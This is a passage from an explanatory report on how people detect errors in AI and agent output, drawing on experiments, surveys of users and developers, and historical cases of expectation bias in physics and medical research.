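Most of the misses in the experiment involved passed tests. One participant ran the test cases and the required tests and, when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Dissanayake and colleagues did not record what output people expected for any given input, so the experiment can't show whether participants accepted results because they fitted a prior belief. Passing tests may have met a general expectation that the code would work, but every silent defect in the experiment would have met it too.

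In 35 tasks, participants produced output that revealed a defect, and they recognised the defect in 30 of them (86%). To do so, they needed an expectation about that particular case, for example that a charge and an equal refund should leave nothing to pay. They could get this expectation from the requirements. Participants more often missed defects because they never ran anything that could have revealed them.

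The 86% is probably too high for users in general. Someone who deliberately tests a refund is already looking for refund mistakes, while people who come across the same output by chance might miss the mistake.

#### Experience, feedback and a recent failure

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. This differs from what Kaufman and colleagues found with assertions, perhaps because these participants had to think up the tests themselves and then repair the code. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, and people who often used AI agents did no better than others.

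After participants saw their results from the first round, the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% to 51%. They went beyond the required tests in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round their checks more often produced output that revealed the defect (57% of tasks, up from 42%), and they were more likely to recognise what it meant. Practice may account for part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Outside a laboratory, people are seldom told which of the outputs they accepted were wrong.

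A visible failure may also make people more alert, though only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after code that had failed the tests, participants repaired 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they repaired 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the second result comes from only six people and, overall, participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure as on those after one. If the effect is real, users of better models would get fewer reminders to check, because those models make obvious errors less often.

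The participants knew researchers were recording them, including their eye movements, and this probably made them more careful. But one said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't deserve much effort. Each task involved a single short function. A real program has many, so a fault could be in more places, but there are also more people and more time to find it.

Silent defects reach real users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 paper on how agents fail the people who use them, mentions a case at Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. Its agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault got into more than 170 apps unnoticed. Anyone who only tried out an app's features could easily have missed it, because finding it requires trying to get in without permission.

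### Are errors getting harder to see?

The second section's example of the better AI is based on the assumption that improvement removes gross errors first. Establishing whether this happens in practice is harder than it sounds.

AI models still made gross errors in early 2025. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an attempt to clean up popular benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. On many of them, most of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the questions or the answer key. After the researchers removed these faults, almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, including some on simple tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since.

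An agent that tests its own work before returning it removes some of the faults that tests can find, which is a reason to expect a larger share of the remaining errors to be silent. Going by the averages in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, the agent's check catches about 61 of every 100 wrong first attempts, and the agent repairs about half of those, leaving some 70 wrong solutions. The check raised no alarm for 39 of the 70. The share of errors that the check missed therefore rises from 39% to more than half, even though there are fewer errors in total.

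An error that isn't visible in an agent's finished work may still be visible in the record of its steps, which a user who looks only at the final result won't see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 72% of them, something earlier in the record contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who had a detailed list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, still missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

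None of these teams tested whether errors are getting harder to see, which would require giving similar people the mistakes that an older and a newer model made on their own in the same tasks. The analysts in 2023 raised no issue with 28% of the faulty analyses they checked. Programmers in the 2026 studies accepted 51% of the wrong assertions and left 61% of the silent defects unrepaired. These percentages do not show a trend, because the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the researchers planted the silent defects. Also, the analysts only had to raise an issue, while the programmers working with the agent had to repair the fault.

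## What users say makes them check

The people in these experiments knew that researchers were watching, and they judged work that the researchers had supplied. Other teams have asked people what they do with AI output when they study or work. Surveys and interviews can reveal why a user checks one answer and accepts another, which an observer often has to guess. But the replies depend on what people noticed, remember and are willing to admit.

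### Answers that look wrong

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 members of the US public online from 8 to 14 May 2025. The respondents matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and household income. In an open question, the researchers asked whether people check results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. They received 890 usable answers.

Three-quarters of those who answered said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, while 24% said they rarely or never check. Only 99 people, or 11%, said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. One respondent asks another person or searches online "if something seems off".

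The true share of people who work this way is probably higher than 11%, because respondents had to think of this reason themselves rather than choose it from a list. Someone who wrote only that they check with a Google search may do so mainly when an answer looks odd. Even people with a rule to check everything may look harder at odd answers. One respondent, whose employer required them to check every response, used another tool for the ones "that seem suspect". People are also unlikely to mention reactions they are barely aware of, such as the slight delay that false statements caused in the spelling experiments.

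Kelley and colleagues warn that users who verify only what looks suspicious may skip verification when all of an output's errors are hard to spot. This report calls these plausible errors.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked more directly about selective checking. Hallucinations are false statements that an AI presents as fact. Between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, the researchers surveyed 192 people online about ChatGPT, recruiting them through their own university, LinkedIn and e-mail. Most were in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do.

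A quarter of the participants said that whether they check an answer depends on what could happen if it were wrong. Others went by their impression of the answer. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another follows their "gut instinct" when an answer seems strange.

Ryser and colleagues also cite surveys that found much less checking. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and in a survey by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. Part of the gap may come from the surveys' wording. Someone who looks closely only at surprising answers could truthfully say that they check sometimes but not regularly, so whether they count as a checker would depend on the question.

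### How students recognise a false answer

In the autumn of 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at a university in Abu Dhabi how they identify hallucinations (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026). Fifty-four replied, and the researchers sorted their replies into 96 useful comments. In 46% of the comments, the students described some kind of verification. Most of these involved looking at other sources, and the rest going back to the same AI, for example by asking the question again.

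The other 54% of comments were about the impression the answer gave. About a quarter of all the comments mentioned answers that were inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. One student recognises a hallucination when the answer is far from the expected one, "even though you don't know how to solve it". Similarly, someone who can't do the subtraction to find a grandmother's age can still see that she isn't 114.

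Several of the other cues concerned style or behaviour. Students became suspicious when an answer was too long or too general, when it gave no sources, or when the AI agreed with everything they said. These cues may help students catch some false answers, but not short, specific ones with believable sources.

Ryser and colleagues recommend that users draw on intuition, especially when they can't verify an answer, though they acknowledge that it can mislead. Shoufan and Esmaeil are concerned that more than half of the comments described intuition, and they want universities to teach fact-checking. Neither team measured how often intuition was right, so their surveys can't show whether users should rely on it. By the earlier formula, intuition helps only if it flags a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

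### Using one's own knowledge

Some people look things up only when they feel unable to judge for themselves. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they might skip the search when they knew enough to tell whether the information was accurate, but otherwise always looked it up. A participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they were more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, when their own knowledge was less help, or when the answer seemed less logical.

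Plausibility checks are most useful on familiar subjects, so it makes sense for users to spend their time on sources for unfamiliar ones. But users have to know the limits of their knowledge. In the experiments with models that argued, even very confident students were often wrong about hard questions. People with firm but mistaken expectations would skip the search in the cases where they need it.

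Other people are less wary of AI output when they know little about the subject. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. One developer said that with an unfamiliar code library "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, "and they looked legit", but said they were no judge of Go.

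The Go developer read every line, which is more than most users would do, but this is a weak check if the reader does not know what correct Go looks like. The feature worked, which is some evidence that the code was correct, but it would also have seemed to work with a silent defect.

### "What I expected" as the standard

Scientists who write code often have strong expectations about their data but less training in software. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty collected 527 written accounts from such researchers between 10 July and 25 August 2025. Nearly all were in the United States, and most were at universities. Each described one real task and then answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?"

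The table shows the main methods in the 506 accounts that were clear enough to analyse. Many accounts mentioned more than one.

| Method | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
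| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Expectations also appear under other headings, so the 11.1% does not measure how many researchers relied on them. In the category for running code, one researcher describes looking at the output to "confirm that it was what I expected". O'Brien and colleagues also treat all of these shares as lower bounds, because they applied a label only when the text explicitly supported it.

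The expectations ranged from vague to exact. One researcher wrote, "I check if the results look reasonable and match what I expect". Others looked for particular faults, such as asymmetry in a table of numbers that should have been symmetric. One made two small data files in which the right answer was easy to work out and ran the code on them. Another used a small dataset for which they already knew the result.

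A more exact expectation can reveal more errors. Many wrong results can seem reasonable, but few will match when a file has a known answer. The researchers who made or chose such files also formed their expectations before the AI produced anything, so its output could not influence what they expected.

An earlier result can also serve as an exact standard, but only if it was right. One researcher accepted the code because "its output data was similar to what I have been using". The old and new data would also be similar if both contained the same mistake, like the subsidiary missing from last year's report.

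Some users said that a surprising result made them look more closely. One researcher asked for a violin plot, a chart showing how values are spread out, and got something slightly different from what they expected. They then read up on the plotting function's settings. But several others treated charts as almost self-evidently correct, and one said of new plots, "I probably accept it immediately".

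O'Brien and colleagues point out that a glance may be the right check when only a chart's colours or labels change. When code moves or filters data, the result often doesn't show whether the code did it correctly, because a chart drawn from the wrong rows can look as neat as a correct one.

Scientists also write code to find out what nobody knows yet, so they may have no correct answer to compare the result with. The best they can do is judge whether the result is in a believable range or moves in a believable direction. They may therefore reject a discovery or accept an error.

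### Confidence in one's own check

O'Brien and colleagues also asked the researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in evaluating the AI's output. Knowing which of the five most common methods a researcher had used did not significantly improve predictions of their confidence. Researchers who mentioned more methods were hardly more confident (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

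Confidence in the evaluation was more closely related to two other ratings: confidence in doing the task without AI (correlation 0.30) and confidence in the AI (0.33). The first correlation makes sense, because someone who could do the task alone usually has a better idea of the right result. The second is more worrying, because believing that the AI is good does not make anyone better at noticing when it is wrong.

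O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the accounts were short, so people who wrote "I ran it" may have done more than they said. The second is that trust in the tool may partly replace checking. They can't tell from their data which is right, and both may be partly true. The experiments with programmers lend some support to the second, since participants were also confident when they had missed an error.

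Researchers with more years of programming experience reported much the same kinds of checks as beginners but were more confident in their own abilities. Those with less than roughly four years' experience tended to rate the AI above themselves for the task they described, while those with more tended to rate themselves higher. The researchers who trusted the AI most relative to their own judgement were probably also the least able to spot its mistakes.

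The confidence questions came from Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who mostly work with information. According to O'Brien and colleagues, workers in that survey who were more confident in the AI evaluated its output less critically, while those more confident in themselves evaluated it more critically. If so, having one's own view of the right answer may encourage checking as well as making it easier.

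But this is a correlation between self-reports. Workers may check less because they trust the AI, or trust it because earlier checks found nothing wrong. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey described the second pattern, and one said they had checked at first but grew more trusting with use. Time also matters. Kelley and colleagues note that the workers in Lee's study named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically.

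### What developers expect of their agents

Users can decide what the result of a task should look like before an agent starts work. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted a plan with the agent or broke the task into small pieces. One said that with a small piece they know what result to expect and in what format, which leaves little room for error. Auditors similarly estimate a figure before looking at the books.

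But the plan is a less independent standard than the auditor's estimate, because the agent helped write it. If the agent misunderstood the task and the developer didn't notice, the finished code will match the plan and both will be wrong. Some developers also treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent did afterwards. One looked at the plan and the final result and said, "I don't care what it does in between".

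Developers also relied on quick looks. One developer scanned the names and inputs of the functions in the new code and asked the agent about any that didn't seem to belong. The developer also compared the agent's work with its own explanation and concluded that it had done the right thing "based on what it said". In the observation study, the program manager who accepted a count of returned products made a similar circular check.

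Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their reports were similar. Such agreement can be good evidence, but only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent survey, from August and September 2026. It analysed responses from 203 developers who use coding agents, in 25 countries, with about two-thirds in the United States. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% looked at the lines that had changed and 38% relied on automated tests. Written requirements are a firmer standard than a general sense of what the code should do, because the developer can check them one by one and a colleague can use the same list.

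About half of these developers (51%) said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 39% said agents often gave them plausible but incorrect output. Most (69%) agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with the amount agents write.

Developers also seem to want agents to pause where they have seen them go wrong, as Wu and colleagues conclude. Among developers who stepped in because agents misunderstood the task, 66% wanted agents to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who stepped in because agents used too much time or money, 63% wanted a pause when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Learning from past errors is reasonable, but it doesn't warn developers about kinds of error they have never caught.

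Knowing about a danger was not enough to make people careful. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The result doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

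### Errors that nobody noticed

Users can't report plausible errors they never noticed. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey recognised this when asked about hallucinations: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Of the participants, 14% were unsure whether they had come across hallucinations and 18% said they had not. Some of the 18% were probably mistaken, but the survey can't show how many.

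The earlier example of a user who checks 1,000 outputs shows how misleading an honest report can be. The user caught 38 gross errors and 6 plausible ones. If a researcher asked what AI mistakes look like, the user would think of these 44, because they don't know about the ones they missed, and say that about 86% were gross. In fact, most of the AI's errors were plausible.

When this user switches to the better AI, the errors they notice fall 87%, from 44 to about 6, but the errors they accept without noticing fall only 56%, from 56 to about 24. The AI therefore seems to the user to have improved more than it has. Someone who checks less as they see fewer mistakes would end up checking too little.

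Shoufan and Esmaeil's students made 87 comments describing problems. Nearly a quarter were about wrong or non-existent sources, and invented information was the next most common complaint. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that these errors dominate because students can easily confirm them, whereas flawed reasoning goes unnoticed. The students' answers don't prove this, because these errors may also have been the most common in the AI's output.

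They also infer that students may catch hallucinations that contradict their expectations and accept those that match their beliefs. This fits the theory and many of the experiments, but they base it on other studies of trust in AI. They did not test in their survey whether students spotted one kind of error more often than the other.

People can be poor at detecting AI hallucinations. In a 2025 study, medical trainees identified them with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex cases. A study like this can measure what people miss because the researchers know which answers are false, while a survey of the same trainees could show only how good they think they are at spotting them.

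People may also claim to check more than they do. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verify what ChatGPT tells them but admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. They may not think of a summary as information that needs checking. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students answered under their own names at their university, which may have encouraged them to sound careful. O'Brien and colleagues caution that some researchers may have overstated their checks, while others left out checks they had made.

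Survey questions can change the answers people give. Ryser and colleagues included an example of a hallucination in their survey, and at least two participants seem to have lost trust in AI only after seeing it. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. Before the survey, this person had no particular reason to go back over the answers they had accepted.

The dates of the surveys matter too. Kelley and colleagues ran theirs in May 2025, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, and O'Brien and colleagues say that most of their respondents were not using agents that run and repair their own code. The interviewed developers were already using agents in mid-2025, but mostly for small tasks. Wu and colleagues' survey is more recent, but they discarded 251 responses completed too quickly. This was a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it may also have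 removed some of the people who are least patient when they check an agent's work.

Some missed errors do come to light later, when a program fails, a client complains or someone else redoes the work. Users can then report them, and may know why they accepted the result at the time. But these are the errors that had visible consequences or were in work that someone had a reason to recheck.

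## Documented errors that fitted or broke expectations

Scientists often remeasure each other's quantities or reuse each other's data, and this sometimes exposes a mistake long after the result was accepted. As far as the published accounts show, the mistakes below did not involve AI. But the researchers and their readers judged results as many AI users do, by whether the results matched their expectations.

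### The charge of the electron

In 1913 the physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, based on measurements of charged oil drops. It was about 0.6% too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman (1974) said in *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, that each later value was a little higher than the one before, until the values settled at the right figure. He thought this happened because experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a fault until they found one, whereas those who got a closer number "didn't look so hard".

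Feynman gave no source for this history, which has become a standard example of confirmation bias. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values that the site's author could find. The modern value is 1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

| Year | Experimenter | Value | Stated uncertainty | Distance from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan (oil drops) | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | −0.64% |
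| 1928 | Wadlund (X-rays) | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin (X-rays) | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | Bearden (X-rays) | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin (X-rays) | 1.6028 | 0.0008 | +0.04% |
| 1935 | Bearden (X-rays) | 1.6023 | 0.0002 | +0.01% |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg (oil drops) | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | −1.07% |

The listed values rise after Millikan's for only three measurements in about three years, and the third is already slightly too high, which shows that the slow climb was shorter than Feynman's story suggests. Wadlund's value fits the story best because it almost matches Millikan's and is more than four times its stated uncertainty below the modern value. Bäcklin's 1929 value is also low, but its uncertainty covers the modern one. The list neither proves nor rules out the behaviour Feynman described, because it is incomplete and published values can't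 show what experimenters threw away.

In *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants*, DuMond (1965) recalls an open argument over the charge on the electron. He was a graduate student at Caltech, where Millikan was in charge, when the X-ray results began to arrive. Physicists measured the wavelength of X-rays, used the X-rays to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and worked out from the spacing and the crystal's density how many atoms a given mass contains. They already knew from electrochemistry the total charge on that number of electrons, so they divided to get the charge on one. This method did not depend on oil or air, and its answer was almost 0.6% higher than Millikan's.

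Millikan held on to his own value, arguing that X-rays sampled only the surface of the crystal, where the spacing might differ. DuMond and others then did experiments that ruled this out, and in 1936 Millikan conceded to DuMond that his value had to change. Millikan, a leading expert, had scrutinized the evidence selectively, but he did so in public and gave his opponents a definite claim to test.

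More oil-drop experiments might not have exposed the mistake, because anyone who used the same figure for viscosity would have repeated it. Bäcklin and Flemberg's oil-drop value was even lower than Millikan's. The X-ray method exposed this shared error because it did not depend on the viscosity of air.

Jeng (2005), in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, reports that Millikan claimed to have published every oil drop from 60 consecutive days, but that his notebook shows he left some out. In many cases the equipment had failed or the drop had not passed a consistency check, but he excluded a few only because their charge was too far from what he thought correct. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that reanalyses the experiment, attributes Millikan's overly narrow uncertainty range to this selection and suggests that a wider range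 might have helped later scientists reach the right value sooner.

DuMond later spent decades combining measurements of physical constants with a colleague, Richard Cohen. They never discarded a result just because it was far from the others, and always looked for a reason in the experiment. The philosopher Kelly defends this practice, but it doesn't remove the problem Feynman described, because the experimenters in his account also found reasons. If researchers look for flaws only in the outlying results, flaws in the central ones remain. DuMond and Cohen avoided this once, when two sets of X-ray results each agreed internally but contradicted each other. They had no clear grounds for choosing between the sets, so they left out both.

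### The record of physical constants

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff examined historical measurements of many constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Their graph of the speed of light, which Jeng reproduces, shows that published values twice clustered around one figure for years and then jumped to another, often many times the stated uncertainty away.

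Something similar happened with a constant that describes a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. The summary of *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a 2012 book chapter, reports that the six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found a cause in the experimental procedure. Someone who compared the fourth or fifth result with the earlier ones in 1972 would have found it plausible.

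The jumps and the narrow uncertainties don't prove that expectations influenced the results. Experimenters who copy each other's methods will get similar results even if they never look at each other's answers, and Jeng points out that people can underestimate errors without favouring any result. Jeng finds stronger evidence in the one exception to Henrion and Fischhoff's pattern. The US National Bureau of Standards maintained a physical standard for the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and experimenters compared it with the unit's definition. They knew the ratio would be 1 if everyone had calibrated correctly. Given the uncertainties they reported, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that their results would be as close to 1 as they were.

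Unusually cautious experimenters who overstated their uncertainties would produce the same pattern. That explanation is less likely because experimenters in the same profession understated their uncertainties for every other constant in the study, where theory gave no answer in advance.

### Wrong results that agreed with theory

An early measurement of the pressure of light by the physicists Nichols and Hull matched the theory to within 1%. Others later reanalysed their data and found that they had used a wrong constant, taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made several mistakes with units. Correcting these mistakes widened the gap to 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull were happy to publish because the agreement was so good, and that they would have rechecked their calculations if the mistakes had made it worse, though nobody can test this now.

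An expectation can also make people give up a correct answer. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a property of the electron that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected a value of 1 and got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The right value is about 2. Around the same time, Barnett independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated the experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison, whom Jeng cites, speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults in their apparatus that pushed the value up and left those that pushed it down.

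Barnett went back and checked, as a careful user might when a trusted AI contradicts them. But knowing the other result may have led Barnett to look for faults in one direction, in which case the second set of experiments was no longer an independent check on the first.

In another case the expectation was hidden in the analysis. In 1859 James Clerk Maxwell modeled gases as colliding particles and concluded that a gas's viscosity should not depend on its density. This surprised him, and he asked George Stokes, who told him that pendulum experiments had shown otherwise. Maxwell's own experiments later confirmed his prediction over a wide range of densities. Stokes then went back to the pendulum analysis and found that it was based on assuming the dependence on density that it seemed to prove.

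### A trial with its groups swapped

In November 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a trial of a support programme for people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half of the 240 patients received three months of help from trained nurses, and the other half received the usual care. The researchers at Johns Hopkins had predicted that the programme would reduce emergency visits and further hospital stays, and it seemed to. Over six months, patients on the programme had an average of 0.72 of these events, compared with 1.40 for the others.

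The reverse was true. Aboumatar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* that the original data labelled the groups 1 and 2, but the analysis needed 0 and 1, and whoever changed the labels swapped the groups. The analyst ran some test programs, but their output showed only a variable called "arm" and not which group each number stood for, so nothing looked wrong.

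Checking the size of the figures could not have caught this error, because the corrected analysis has the same averages with the columns swapped. Only the direction of the result could have looked odd, and the researchers had predicted that direction.

Others accepted the result too. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reported it. According to HCPLive's *Self Care COPD Program Lowered Hospital Readmissions*, the lead researcher planned to repeat the study in a wider variety of hospitals. JAMA published an editorial alongside the trial. According to AJMC's trade-press report *Intense Support for Hospitalized Patients With COPD Results in Fewer Readmissions*, the editorial predicted that changes in how US hospitals are paid would encourage them to adopt such programmes.

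JAMA retracted the paper in October 2019, almost 11 months after it appeared, and published a corrected version. The same three commentators wrote the new editorial. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* reports their suggestion that frequent contact with nurses had made patients anxious and led them to seek unnecessary care. It adds that the new result is consistent with other research, since trials of such programmes have had mixed results and some recent ones also found harm. So informed readers could find a believable explanation for either the benefit or the harm. Checking a result against expectations can't reveal that someone has swapped it with its opposite if the expectations fit both.

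The retraction notice does not say how the researchers first noticed the swap. Afterwards, two statisticians independently repeated the main analysis, and the team rechecked all the data. They found other mistakes unrelated to the labels. For some patients who died after the six-month study period, the original analysis had filled in the worst possible quality-of-life score instead of treating it as missing. It had also missed two hospital stays and summarised the patients' medicines incorrectly. With the labels and the scores corrected, the improvement in quality of life disappeared as well.

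Aboumatar and colleagues also ran an extra analysis to find out which patients had done worse, because they considered the increase paradoxical. Their statistics centre now requires analysts to compare the group labels with the trial team's list at the start and end of every analysis, and a second person reviews the match. This procedure does not depend on anyone finding the result surprising.

AI agents make the same kind of mistake. The faulty access checks at the app-building service Lovable, mentioned earlier, were also reversed.

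### Errors found by using the data again

In 2024 another JAMA journal retracted a trial from China which had found that vaping was better than nicotine gum at helping people to stop smoking, and no worse than a prescription drug. The paper had attracted a lot of attention in the two months since it appeared. The researchers themselves alerted the editors to coding errors that had put participants in the wrong groups, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024). They found the errors only when they started a second analysis of the same data. A company that commissions a single analysis for a single decision may never use the data again, and so may never find such errors.

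Another retracted paper reported the reassuring result that children's COVID symptoms usually clear up within two weeks. Retraction Watch's *‘Coding’ errors prompt retraction of paper on long COVID in kids* explains that the analysis had counted children with missing data as free of symptoms and had left out 15 children because of a wrong cut-off date. These and other errors made the estimated rate of long COVID less than a third of what it should have been. Few readers probably thought such a low rate of lasting illness in children was impossible.

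### Why cases can't show how often the check fails

An error becomes a documented case only if people accept it and somebody later exposes it. The user in the earlier example checked 1,000 AI outputs, caught 44 errors and missed 56. The 44 would leave no public trace, because the user would correct them or ask the AI again. If a newspaper later reported five of the 56, its readers would not know about the other 51 or the 44 that the user caught. They might conclude that the check is useless, although it caught 44% of the errors. Readers therefore cannot work out the hit rate or the number of errors still in circulation from documented cases.

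The known cases are not a fair sample of accepted errors either, because an error that fits expectations gives people no reason to recheck it. Physicists kept remeasuring the electron's charge because they needed the value, but few people will ever recalculate last year's sales growth.

Reviews of published corrections have the same limitation. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* examined 884 retraction notices and found problems with producing or collecting data in 42% of them and with preparing or analysing data in 28%. These percentages describe errors that somebody noticed, admitted and considered serious, so they can't show how common such errors are in unretracted papers.

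Mistakes that are easy to see may also be more likely to be documented. *Does haste make waste?* looked at 19 published corrections to studies of COVID-19 treatments. The errors were most often in the abstract, the title or the list of authors, and only one was serious. Perhaps the studies contained few serious errors. But any reader can see a mistake in a title, and authors will notice if their own names are wrong, while neither will see a reversed label in the analysis code.

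Jeng's history is also biased because its cases were chosen to show expectations influencing results. It would leave out a case in which a physicist got a surprising number, checked the apparatus and found a real fault, although such cases may be far more common.

Researchers can avoid the problem if they have an independent record of every result, including those nobody doubted. Jeng describes a 1978 review by Robert Rosenthal of 21 psychology studies in which people wrote down responses that a machine also recorded. The studies included about 140,000 observations by more than 300 observers. Roughly two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers. The machine records revealed errors whether or not they had looked odd to anyone, but they could not show whether observers made more errors in the direction they hoped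 for or corrected more of the unwelcome ones.

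## Trials of ways to improve the check

The observers in Rosenthal's review could be corrected against a machine's record. Most people who use AI have only their own judgement, and researchers have tried to improve it. In experiments with people judging AI output, they have made participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, asked them to write down reasons, and shown them evidence. Blind analysis, which keeps the user's expectation out of the check, comes from physics, where scientists apply it to their own measurements. Two tests from 2026 have the same aim, but they test the AI agent and involve no human checker. Rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs is a proposal based on arithmetic.

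### Answering before the AI does

A four-second delay and a prize made no clear difference to the students with faulty calculators. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried stronger measures on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

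Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group worked without AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
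| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The stricter designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so a gain of 19 points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. It rose by only 1, which implies that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right.

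The table combines the three stricter designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. The experiment therefore can't show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking. Participants found the stricter designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more from the stricter designs. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time instead of 2%. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

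Answering before seeing the AI's answer should help because it keeps the user's answer independent. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues also expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.

But choosing an answer first also gives people something to defend. The same paper mentions evidence that people may resist advice they didn't ask for when it contradicts their first idea. The researchers used the 30-second wait because they expected people to form a hypothesis while they waited and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. This plausibility check will favour a wrong explanation if the hypothesis is wrong.

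Later experiments show signs of both effects. Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment lost little confidence when they kept their diagnosis against the AI's advice. But confident students in Jones and colleagues' experiment gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so commitment did not protect all beliefs equally. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much of the resistance came from committing to an answer beforehand.

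The manager in the invented example could write down "4% to 6%" before opening the agent's report. But she would still accept the wrong 5.5% and doubt the true 2.1%, perhaps more firmly than before. Writing down what her estimate depends on, such as refunds staying level, might help more, because she would then know what to look up. The experiments did not test this suggestion.

### Writing down a reason

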